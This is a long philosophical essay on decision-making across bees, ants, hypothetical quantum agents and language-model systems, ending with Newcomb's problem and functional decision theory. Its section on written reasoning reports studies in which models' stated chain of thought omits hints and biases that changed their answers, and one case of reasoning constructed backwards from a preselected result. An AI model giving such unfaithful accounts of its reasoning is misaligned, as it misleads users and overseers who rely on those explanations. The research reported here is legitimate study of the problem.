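People often deliberate over choosing a home. Honeybees also choose homes, but in a way that might seem alien if we found it on another planet. When a strong colony divides, the queen and about half the workers leave the hive and cluster on a branch. A few hundred of them, the scouts, look for a hollow tree. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, in which the angle of her run gives the direction of the site and the duration of the run gives the distance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may then dance for it too.

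Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose. They took five swarms, one at a time, to an island off Maine with hardly any trees, and set out five nest boxes. One box had a volume of 40 litres, which bees like, and the others had 15 litres, which they will accept. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. If they had chosen at random, the probability of that result would have been

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064

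In two of the successful trials, the scouts found one of the small boxes about four hours before the large one. In the trial that failed, scouts visited the large box but hardly danced for it, and nobody knows why.

The mechanism depends on how long scouts dance. In one swarm, a dance for a large box contained about 38 waggle runs on average, and a dance for a small one about 14. The difference then grows, as Seeley, Visscher and Passino explained in American Scientist in 2006. Each time a scout returns from her site, she shortens her dance by about 15 circuits. If one scout starts with 90 circuits and another with 30, their totals are:

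90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315  
30 + 15 = 45

A threefold difference has become sevenfold, and the bees that each scout recruits go on to recruit others. Once about 15 bees are at one site together, scouts return to the swarm and stimulate the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. When the researchers spread the scouts thinly by putting five good boxes side by side, swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was a single box. So the trigger seems to be the number of bees at a site rather than agreement among the dancers.

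Very few scout bees visit more than one site. In an experiment with two boxes, researchers removed every bee that had visited both, about 18 per cent of the scouts, and the swarms still chose without delay. But the boxes were equally good, so comparing them would have been of limited use, as Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) point out in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*.

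Their own experiment gave ants two nests, a dark one that they preferred and a brighter one. Each ant carried a radio tag, and automatic doors shut her out of one nest once she had entered the other. When the nests were far apart, all three colonies moved into the better one. When the nests were close together, one colony chose the better nest and two split up, but without the restriction all three split up. The median time to reach a choice was 38 minutes with or without the restriction. With only six colonies, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but individual ants clearly didn't need to compare the nests. The results fit a simple rule in which each ant accepts a nest if it meets her own fixed standard and otherwise keeps searching. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* adds that individual bees and ants also seem to do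 little comparing when they choose where to feed.

In a swarm of bees, support for one site reduces support for the others, so the swarm does more than add up separate judgements. Seeley et al. (2011) gave swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts from each with a different colour of paint. Scouts sometimes butt a dancer with their heads while vibrating briefly, and a dancer that receives enough of these "stop signals" stops dancing. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. So it makes sense to say that the swarm compares the sites, even if no individual bee does.

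It is harder to say whether the swarm *decides*. Seeley and Buhrman define decision-making as choosing a course of action from several alternatives, which doesn't require a forecast. The swarm fits the abstract definition better than the slime mould does, because each dance represents a place where the swarm could go, and the dance's strength works as a score. But the score need not be a forecast of what living there would be like. A scout may respond to a large cavity without expecting anything of it, because colonies whose scouts did so survived more winters. Visits to a good box fell sharply after Seeley and Buhrman enlarged its entrance, but this doesn't show that the scouts were predicting anything, because they could see the change when they visited.

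If thoroughness were the test, the swarm would do rather well. Scouts typically examine a dozen or more sites and assess at least six properties of each, which is more than many of the people who chose homes in the study by Morris and colleagues seem to have considered.

The swarm also provides unexpected support for Minsky. In many models of the race to a threshold in primate brains, the neurons gathering evidence for one option also inhibit those gathering evidence for the others. Seeley and colleagues found the same arrangement among bees, and their mathematical model suggests that the inhibition prevents deadlock between equally good sites. They call this an "astonishing convergence" between brain and swarm in *House-hunting honey bees shed light*, a University of Bristol news item about the research. Perhaps there are only a few good ways to choose between options, and evolution has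 arrived at them repeatedly.

The researchers looked for inhibition among bees because models of the brain include it, which is a reason for some caution about the resemblance. The bees' behavior also resembles what neurons do rather than what people are aware of doing. An alien could settle its choices by the same kind of race between options without ever considering a reason.

### Minds that can't copy

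Physics may rule out some kinds of alien mind. Adlam and colleagues argue that a purely quantum system can't meet their three conditions for agency, which are building a model of the world, using it to evaluate actions, and reliably performing the best one. They call a system purely quantum if it lacks the processes, such as constant interaction with large surroundings, that make everyday objects appear to have definite states.

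The obstacle is copying. A qubit, the smallest unit of quantum information, can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩, or in a combination of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to a combination is the combination of what it does to the parts. Given α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it must therefore produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two real copies would be

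(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These are the same only if α or β is zero, so no machine can copy every possible state. This is the no-cloning theorem.

Besides copying its world model to try out each action, an agent has to copy information from its surroundings to build the model in the first place. A quantum agent could instead remove a state from its surroundings and keep it, but it would then have a model of something that was no longer there. It could also make imperfect copies. Physicists measure their quality by fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and averages 1/2 for a random guess. The best general method of making M copies from one original gives each a fidelity of

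(2M + 1) / 3M

That is 5/6 for two copies, 0.7 for ten, and close to 2/3 for a large number of copies. The more actions the agent considers, the worse its information about each one is.

Even with an unlimited supply of perfect copies, linearity would also interfere with choosing. In one example, the agent wants a qubit to be in the state |0⟩, and can either leave it alone or flip it. Leaving it alone would give a fidelity of 0.75 with the desired state, and flipping it 0.25. But the agent's comparison doesn't select a single action, so the circuit carries out a mixture of the two, with a fidelity of only 0.625. The agent would have done better to leave the qubit alone without comparing the options.

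This result poses no problem for aliens made of ordinary matter, even though everything is ultimately quantum. An agent can copy the state of its surroundings perfectly if it knows in advance that the state will come from a particular set of clearly distinguishable states, and the everyday world provides such a set. The result does apply to more exotic proposals, such as a mind that consists entirely of an isolated quantum state.

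The result also constrains an agent only if one accepts the three conditions, and Adlam and colleagues say that theirs is not the only concept of agency. Someone who thinks bacteria are agents because they keep themselves alive can ignore the result. The abstract definition is less strict, so imperfect copies might be good enough for considering and forecasting, though a system that performs a mixture of actions has not clearly chosen one.

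The "quantum agents" in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* don't contradict the result, because they carry out a given strategy rather than work out which is best. They can do this with less heat than any classical device, even when their inputs and outputs are entirely classical. In one family of tasks, a classical agent's energy use per second grows without limit as the time between steps shrinks, while a quantum agent's stays bounded. This makes Salamon's doubt concrete. Where heat matters most, the most efficient machine might follow a policy without considering any options.

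### Recognising an alien mind

Davidson argued in the 1970s that we could identify an alien mind as a mind only by finding it largely rational by our own standards.

Imagine the creature makes a certain sound whenever it rains. An explorer will guess that the sound means "it's raining", but this assumes that the creature notices the rain and usually tells the truth. If the creature might believe anything, the explorer cannot tell what the sound means. Actions raise the same problem. A creature that walks to a lake may be thirsty and believe the lake contains water, or it may hate water and believe the lake is dry land. Countless other pairs of belief and desire would explain the same walk. The explorer can narrow them down only by assuming that the creature's beliefs mostly fit its evidence and one another, and that its actions mostly serve its desires. Davidson called this assumption charity.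 He thought that where it fails completely, we have no reason to speak of beliefs, desires or decisions.

Research on bees followed a similar pattern. In the 1950s the zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on a swarm although they carried no nectar or pollen, and wondered whether they were reporting nest sites. He sometimes managed to run beneath a swarm all the way to its new home, which was always where the last dances had indicated. If the dances had borne no relation to the sites, nobody could have worked out what they meant. (Davidson, who tied beliefs to language, wouldn't have credited the bees with any.)

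One reply is that charity reveals a limit on us, not on the aliens. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could never understand Maxwell's equations, and if one of them developed a philosophy like Davidson's, he might conclude that there was nothing to understand. He would be wrong, and we could be making the same mistake about minds more advanced than ours.

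Davidson can answer that part of having beliefs is being largely rational, so an alien that nobody could interpret wouldn't have beliefs. Nagel's example doesn't fully meet this answer, because his permanent nine-year-olds could still make sense of most of what a physicist does, such as eating lunch or coming in out of the rain. The example shows that a mind we can partly interpret may have thoughts we can't grasp, but not that there could be a mind we couldn't interpret at all. However, Davidson's answer depends on "our standards" being the standards of reason itself, and a species that has reasoned for only a short time should be wary of assuming that they are.

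The principle of charity concerns only how beliefs, desires and actions fit together, so an alien could satisfy it without feeling that its options were open or weighing them one at a time. Minsky's sparseness principle also offers some hope of interpreting the alien correctly. If two meanings fit everything a speaker says, one is probably far more complicated, and both the alien and the explorer are likely to have found the simpler one first. Minsky expects this to work for ideas such as number, but to fail at some point as ideas become more complicated.

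If Davidson is right about how we recognise minds, our first discoveries of alien intelligence could mislead us. Even if explorers found a dozen alien species that all made decisions much as humans do, they couldn't conclude that intelligence always takes this form, because most alien minds might be quite different and the explorers might have failed to recognise them.

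## Whether present AI systems make decisions

Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) proposes a test for AI systems that resembles the way Davidson's explorer recognises an alien mind. On this test, a system has free will in a practical sense if we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. Free will in this sense requires neither consciousness nor an exception to the laws of physics.

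A system could decide things without having free will, but List's test is still relevant because he spells out what explaining something as an agent involves. Such an explanation assumes that the agent has several options, somehow evaluates them in view of its goals, and picks one on that basis. This is close to the abstract definition. List allows the evaluation to be anything from slow deliberation to fast instinct, so he doesn't accept the deliberation requirement. But his test doesn't explicitly require a forecast, and it concerns what the best explanation of a system assumes rather than what happens inside the system.

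List takes control to mean that an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Suppose a committee member raises his arm to vote yes. His intention causes the movement because he wouldn't have raised his arm without that intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his brain cells is too detailed to explain the vote in this way. The equivalent question for a program is whether its goals and its picture of the world sometimes explain its actions better than the individual steps of its algorithm do.

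List treats determinism in a similar way. A complete description of a computer's circuits may leave only one possible next step even when a coarser description, in terms of beliefs and goals, leaves several. He thinks the second kind of possibility is what matters for choice, in people as well as machines. McCall and Lowe would disagree, since they require the alternatives to be physically open.

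Chess computers fail the test. List describes one that evaluates every legal move and plays the one it rates best. By the abstract definition, this is deciding if the rating is a forecast. But List says the machine lacks free will, because we can describe it as following a fixed rule from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He acknowledges in a footnote that this description may not eliminate choice if the rule has to refer to how the machine rates moves.

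A more complex AI system might pass because nobody can explain it in practice without treating it as an agent. That may be an acceptable test of free will, but it is a bad test of deciding. Two programs could compare the same two roads in the same way, yet only one might pass because the rest of it was harder to describe. List's 2024 draft set a stricter standard, under which treating the system as an agent must be "explanatorily indispensable". A system would fail that standard as soon as somebody found another adequate explanation.

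### Voyager and the drone

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies List's conditions to agents built on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Such an agent is a program that lets the model act, for example by running code the model writes.

One of Martela's examples is Voyager, an agent that explores the video game Minecraft. According to *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how such agents discover tools, Voyager's language model, GPT-4, proposes an objective that suits the current state of the game, writes code to achieve it, and stores the code if it succeeds. *Voyager* (2023), the paper that introduced the agent, adds that the model receives error reports and checks whether the task is complete.

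Martela's other example is Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. He argues that the only viable way to explain either system is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will. He doesn't claim that either system has physical free will, which would require intentions to alter physical chains of causes. According to Aalto University's press release about the paper, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the two cases apply broadly to the language-model agents now available.

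Voyager is a good example of goals and control, since the code it writes depends on the objective it has just proposed. The drone is weaker evidence about real systems because it is imaginary and has whatever abilities its inventor gives it.

It is less clear that Voyager compares alternatives. To get rotten flesh, it has to recognise that zombies drop it, then find and kill one. Recognising this is a simple forecast, and GPT-4 had basic knowledge of Minecraft from its training. But a program could propose one sensible objective after another without ever comparing two. Treating Voyager as an agent would explain its behaviour either way, but the abstract definition requires it to have considered more than one action.

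### Autonomy without free will

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology, argues that List conflates functional autonomy with the kind of free will that responsibility requires. It proposes three levels. Functional autonomy is the ability to choose and adapt without a human intervening, and current AI systems have at most that. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values, which the paper holds takes consciousness because caring about values involves feeling. Moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

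This is an objection to calling AI systems free, but not to saying that they decide, since even the first level includes an ability to *choose*. The woman at the fork made a decision when she took the coast road, even though she didn't revise any ultimate goal.

Some of the critique's evidence comes from experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. Emotions such as guilt and pride also influenced these judgements. The experiments show what people associate with free will, which may differ from what it requires. List can add that he already separates free will from responsibility, which he thinks also requires moral understanding. The critique's claim that he gives beliefs and goals no causal power is also a misreading, because his condition of control is that they cause the action.

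### Aims set by somebody else

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that AI systems neither act nor decide. He says agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In his view, AI systems get their aims from outside and behave deterministically, and any variation in a chatbot's answers comes from randomness its developers built in.

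Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representations is factually wrong about at least some of them. List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode coordinates in space or time. Rehak also requires a conscious moment, one of the five kinds of resemblance to human deliberation, without arguing for it. Under that requirement, a shopper who takes the usual coffee without thinking would not be making a decision.

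The objection about aims is more difficult. Engineers give a navigation program the aim of getting drivers home quickly, and they modify it if it does something else. But people don't choose to feel hunger or to want company. Evolution gave them those desires, and their parents, schools and friends added others. If a decision couldn't serve aims that came from outside, the woman at the fork couldn't decide, since she never chose to care about her friends.

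An agent can make decisions even if someone else gave it its aims on purpose. A doctor whose parents raised her to be one, and who has never questioned it, still decides how to treat her patients. So although engineers give programs their aims on purpose, while evolution has no purposes, this difference doesn't show that programs can't make decisions.

People can also revise the aims they were given, which a navigation program can't do. But they revise an aim by appealing to other things they care about, and they didn't choose all of those. On this point, the critique of List follows the philosopher Robert Kane, who requires free agents to be the ultimate source of their own ends. List thinks nobody could have free will if it required control over everything that shaped one's character.

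One can choose the means to an aim without choosing the aim. A taxi driver, for example, may choose the route but not the destination. Miehling and colleagues define their kind of agency as autonomy in means, and treat autonomy in ends as a stronger condition. An aim set from outside limits what a system decides about, but doesn't show that it decides nothing. An organisation can also be responsible for a system that makes decisions, though Rehak worries that calling AI systems agents draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them.

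### Weizenbaum's contrast

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a related criticism half a century ago. In 1966 he developed ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist by inserting the user's words into ready-made questions. Rehak recounts that Weizenbaum was astonished when people credited it with empathy and a personality, and that he became one of the fiercest critics of exaggerated claims about computers.

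In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which is a kind of calculation and so can be programmed, from choosing, which is the product of judgment. He thought calculation couldn't replace judgment. In his terms, even a simple route planner decides, and the question is whether any machine can choose.

McCall and Lowe's Jane needs something like judgment to settle how much beach life matters to her, whereas someone else sets how much each factor counts in a navigation program. Language models are harder to classify. Nobody gives them a number for beach life, yet they can compare two vacations and recommend one. They may be exercising judgment or reproducing the judgments of people whose writing they learned from, and ELIZA shows that a fluent reply isn't enough to tell which.

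### Planning a rhyme

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually outputs a likely one. This resembles Salamon's CSA, with words as actions and probabilities as payoffs. But in basic training, the model learns to estimate which word comes next in a text, not what would result from using it. Further training can favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, but this trial-and-error process need not teach the model to forecast results either. Researchers have to examine a model's internal workings to find out whether it looks ahead.

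Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model was writing word by word without much forethought.

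To study the model, they built a more interpretable replacement for parts of it, made up of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then intervened in the original model. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing "rabbit" made the line end in "habit", and suppressing the rhyme made it end in "jaguar". In another test, suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and activating a feature for "green" affected the last word only when done at the line break.

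The model therefore represents more than one possible ending, and one of them helps determine what it writes. This meets part of the abstract definition. But the model seems to select an ending and write towards it, rather than predict where each option would lead. The evidence is also limited, because Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

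Later work suggests that some models plan more than others. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of hidden planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. By its definition, planning succeeds if an early representation helps cause the planned word and if the words in between make that word more likely.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes an experiment on the words leading up to a rhyme. The experiment altered models' rhyme features and measured how much of the original line they wrote before departing from it. This changed the line more than adding ordinary randomness to the choice of words did in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion.

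Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give a reason for caution. They tested models of more than ten sizes from three families and found that a probe could read the coming rhyme from their activity at the line break. But replacing this activity had a clear effect in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others hardly used the information at the line break and relied throughout on the rhyming word in the first line.

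These results may be compatible. Altering a rhyme feature shows that a model would respond to a different plan, while replacing the activity at the line break tests whether the model relies on a plan it stored there.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The text can look very much like human deliberation, with options, objections and changes of mind. But it functions as deliberation only if it affects the answer, which researchers can test by removing or altering the text.

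In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes out first. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, and compared the model's answers with and without it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three other sets of questions.

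A model's stated reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), or suggested a wrong answer to them. Across 13 tasks, these biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations did not mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

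A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about Anthropic's research, compares such cases with the rhyme. In one maths example, Claude settled on the number that the calculation should reach, then worked out steps that looked like the route to it. People in the choice-blindness experiments did something similar when they gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

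A hidden step that looks nothing like deliberation can also determine the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. The model had used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

Whether or not a model's text resembles human deliberation is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is deliberating. On the algebra problems, the text looked like reasoning and often changed the answer, so it is a better candidate for deliberation than text that has no effect on the answer. However, these experiments used older models, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

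### Choosing experiments

Research is a good place to look for forecasts by current models, because nobody can run every experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 language models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert described each experiment in words, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

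One sample problem, not used in the test, is to train a small language model to predict text in nine languages. The researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion, which contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share and measure how well the model predicts each one.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Older models made much less use of the choices available to them. OpenAI's o1, for example, often did little more than adjust the settings of its first workable solution.

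As in chess, good results alone don't show that a model forecasts. More direct evidence comes from a version of the test that made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model often wrote numerical predictions of their results and listed conditions for abandoning them. This is close to the abstract definition if the predictions influenced what the model did next.

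Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, along with the scores of the experiments before each one, and asked for the next score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale. Random variation would leave even a perfect predictor with an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed half of the gap between these two figures, reaching an error of about 0.41.

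A model that can make predictions when asked might not use them when it chooses, and the predictions it writes down might not affect its choices, as can be the case with other written reasoning. But Opus 5.0 became more efficient as it generated more text. Making it think between experiments raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38, though with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18, this gain could be due to chance. The model also searched the research literature more widely in that version, so the predictions may not explain the gain. Current models probably choose some experiments by what they expect to learn or gain from them, but changing a model's expectations and observing its next choice would provide better evidence.

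On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told two models that there would be a final score but not how it would be calculated. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. In almost every attempt, the models built their own tests of success, and Opus 5.0 often used public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. Jaffe and Sherburn still set the overall aim, but the models had to work out what achieving it would involve.

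The models' choices also differed from those of the experts. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It often combined several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually made one change at a time. These differences might count against the model under a strict deliberation requirement, but they don't matter under the abstract definition.

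TasteVal supplies the problems, so it doesn't test whether models can tell which problems are worth solving. That ability is closer to what Weizenbaum meant by judgment, and models seem to be worse at it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Judging research ideas is hard for people too. In TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, human researchers agree with the benchmark about which proposal is better only an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

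## Calling a non-human agent's choice irrational

Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, and an expert reading its logs might say that it should have done so more often. People say similar things about chess programs that lose a rook and navigation programs that send a driver into a traffic jam. They can say this without calling the program irrational. If a planet were heading for Earth, we might say that it should turn aside, but we would only be expressing our own wishes, not claiming that the planet had made a mistake.

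A system chooses irrationally only if it passes over an option that is better by a standard that applies to the system, such as a goal it is pursuing. The system must also be able to fall short of that standard. If we infer its goals from its behaviour, so that whatever it does counts as what it wanted, it can never make a mistake. The fault must also lie in how the system chose, not just in a bad result. The woman at the fork does not choose irrationally by taking the motorway on an evening when a jam is very unlikely, even if she meets one.

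A chess program can meet all these conditions. It has other legal moves, its goal is to win, and it may miss a win that its own search should have found. For Fable, the expert would have to show that checking a result was worth the computing time.

When we call an agent's choice irrational, we may be criticising the act, the procedure that produced it, or the agent's design. Suppose a navigation program chooses the motorway on a Friday evening. The act was a mistake if the program's own data favoured the coast road. The procedure was faulty if it ignored traffic data on Fridays, even if the motorway happened to be clear. The design was poor if the engineers could easily have supplied live traffic data and didn't.

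The verdicts on an agent's act, its procedure and its design can differ. A memory fault can make a sound procedure produce a bad act. A procedure that checks only three routes will sometimes miss the best one, but engineers may still be right to use it if checking every route would take too long. The verdicts are especially hard to separate in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's design affects how much money is on offer.

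### A program and two boxes

The chooser in Newcomb's problem is usually a person, but it could also be a program. The program can take either the closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time predicted that the program would take only that box. Otherwise, it is empty. The program has all this information, and its only goal is to win as much money as possible for its owner.

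Predicting a person this well may be impossible, but predicting a program can be easy. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor could copy a program, run the copy on a faster computer in the same artificial surroundings, and see what the copy does.

If we use the probability of each outcome *given* what the program does, the expected values in dollars are:

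EU(closed box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000  
EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So the program should take only the closed box. By the same calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

The causal argument starts from the fact that the predictor has finished its work. The money is in the closed box or it isn't, and nothing the program does now can change that. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Then:

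EU(closed box only) = 1,000,000p  
EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so a program that leaves the open box behind gives up $1,000 for nothing.

### Which "what would happen if"

Neither argument contains an arithmetical mistake. According to Salamon, people who disagree about what the chooser *should* do are disagreeing about which version of "what would happen if" to use. They can all accept the expected-utility formula but disagree about how to work out the probabilities in it.

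The first calculation used the evidential reading, and the argument for taking both boxes used the causal one. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a functional reading, in which we imagine the program's decision procedure giving a different output. If the predictor worked from an accurate model of that procedure, its prediction would change too. So the functional reading, like the evidential one, gives 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

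The evidential and functional readings disagree in other cases. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades shares. The agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. The researcher will ask the agent for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse, but not otherwise. The researcher explains all this when making the request.

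Once the request arrives, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. An agent that uses the evidential reading therefore pays $100 million rather than learn that it has lost $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. Before any request arrives, the expected losses in millions of dollars are:

Agent that pays: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2  
Agent that refuses: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

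The causal and functional readings both recommend refusing.

Someone who calls the program irrational for taking both boxes is therefore relying on a particular standard of rationality. If the program correctly applied a different standard, the criticism is of the standard built into its procedure.

The right answer may also depend on how the predictor works. Neal defends the causal reading, and recommends taking both boxes when the prediction comes from statistics about broad categories of chooser. But if the predictor runs a detailed simulation, he argues, even the causal reading favours one box. The chooser can't tell whether it is the original, which collects the money, or the simulation, whose choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. If these are equally likely, taking one box rather than two gains, on average:

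0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500

This argument assumes that the simulation wants the original to get the money. It also assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious, since otherwise people could infer from their own consciousness that they were the original. Neal says it isn't clear that the right choice for an AI system is the right one for a human, partly because it is hard to say whether a program and its exact copy would be two conscious beings or one. But the argument may work better for a program, because a program that isn't conscious can't use consciousness to tell that it is the original, and both copies have the goal of winning money for the same owner.

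### The regress of designers

One way to choose between the readings is to ask what kind of agent we would build. Suppose you are designing Salamon's Joe to win money for you, and you accept the causal reading. If the predictor hasn't examined Joe yet, you should build him to take one box, because his design will help cause the prediction. If the predictor has already made the prediction and you can still rewrite Joe, you should make him take both.

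Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern when a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. Someone writing the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, because both copies will do the same. But on the causal reading, someone who can change one copy afterwards should make it defect, because this won't affect the other copy.

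According to Salamon, Joe inherits his "would" from his designer. If you designed Joe, then when he considers what would happen if he took one box, he uses your model of what would happen if you built a Joe who takes one box. But this doesn't explain where your standard came from. If somebody designed you, you inherited it from that designer, whose standard also needs explaining.

Salamon thinks this regress is harmless and even useful, because we can study which kinds of designer would build which kinds of agent, and in what circumstances, without finding a first designer. That seems right, but asking what a good designer would build doesn't give us a neutral standard, because designers can also disagree about whether to use the evidential or the causal reading. Suppose the boxes are already full or empty, and two designers each believe that the predictor foresaw how they would now rewrite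 Joe. The one who uses the evidential reading will make him take one box, and the one who uses the causal reading will make him take both.

It does help in the more common case, where the designer acts before the predictor. Both designers would then build a Joe who takes one box. A defender of the causal reading must say that Joe's design is excellent but that he does the wrong thing when he faces the boxes.

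### Built to win

Yudkowsky and Soares find that result unacceptable. They judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get on average. Suppose 100 programs of each kind face a predictor that is right 99 times out of 100:

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that take one box | 99 win $1,000,000 each | 1 wins nothing | $990,000 |
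| Programs that take both | 1 wins $1,001,000 | 99 win $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could equally reward agents for always picking the alphabetically first option, and nobody would conclude that this is a good way to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it expects the agent to do. An agent can get the million using any procedure that predictably leads it to take one box.

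Some defenders of functional decision theory call a problem "fair", roughly, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which the theory does worse than a rival, but they admit that nobody has defined fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish any program that does the same as a stored copy of program F. The penalty depends only on actions, yet F will always lose because it always matches its copy, while other programs may win.

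Neal raises a different difficulty. If the predictor uses only broad categories, it has no model of the program's procedure, so the functional reading may recommend taking both boxes. Those who follow that reading would then win as little as the causal theorists, and the argument from average winnings would count against them too.

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He distinguishes what an engineer should build from what it is rational to choose. He says decision theorists have long accepted that it is sometimes better to be irrational.

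In one of Schwarz's examples, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people seldom blackmail those who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this advice is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

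Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional agents do better, since that depends on what we compare. In the table, Yudkowsky and Soares compare average winnings. But if we compare programs that face the same contents in the closed box, those that take both boxes always win $1,000 more than those that take only the closed one. Schwarz thinks a better test of a theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about.

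The result also depends on the environment, because someone might punish agents for using functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, but a sensible engineer would still take it into account. The result depends on what the agents care about, too. An engineer could build an agent that uses the causal reading but resists blackmail out of pride, or one that cooperates with its copy because it cares about the copy's score as much as its own. Neither agent would need a new decision theory.

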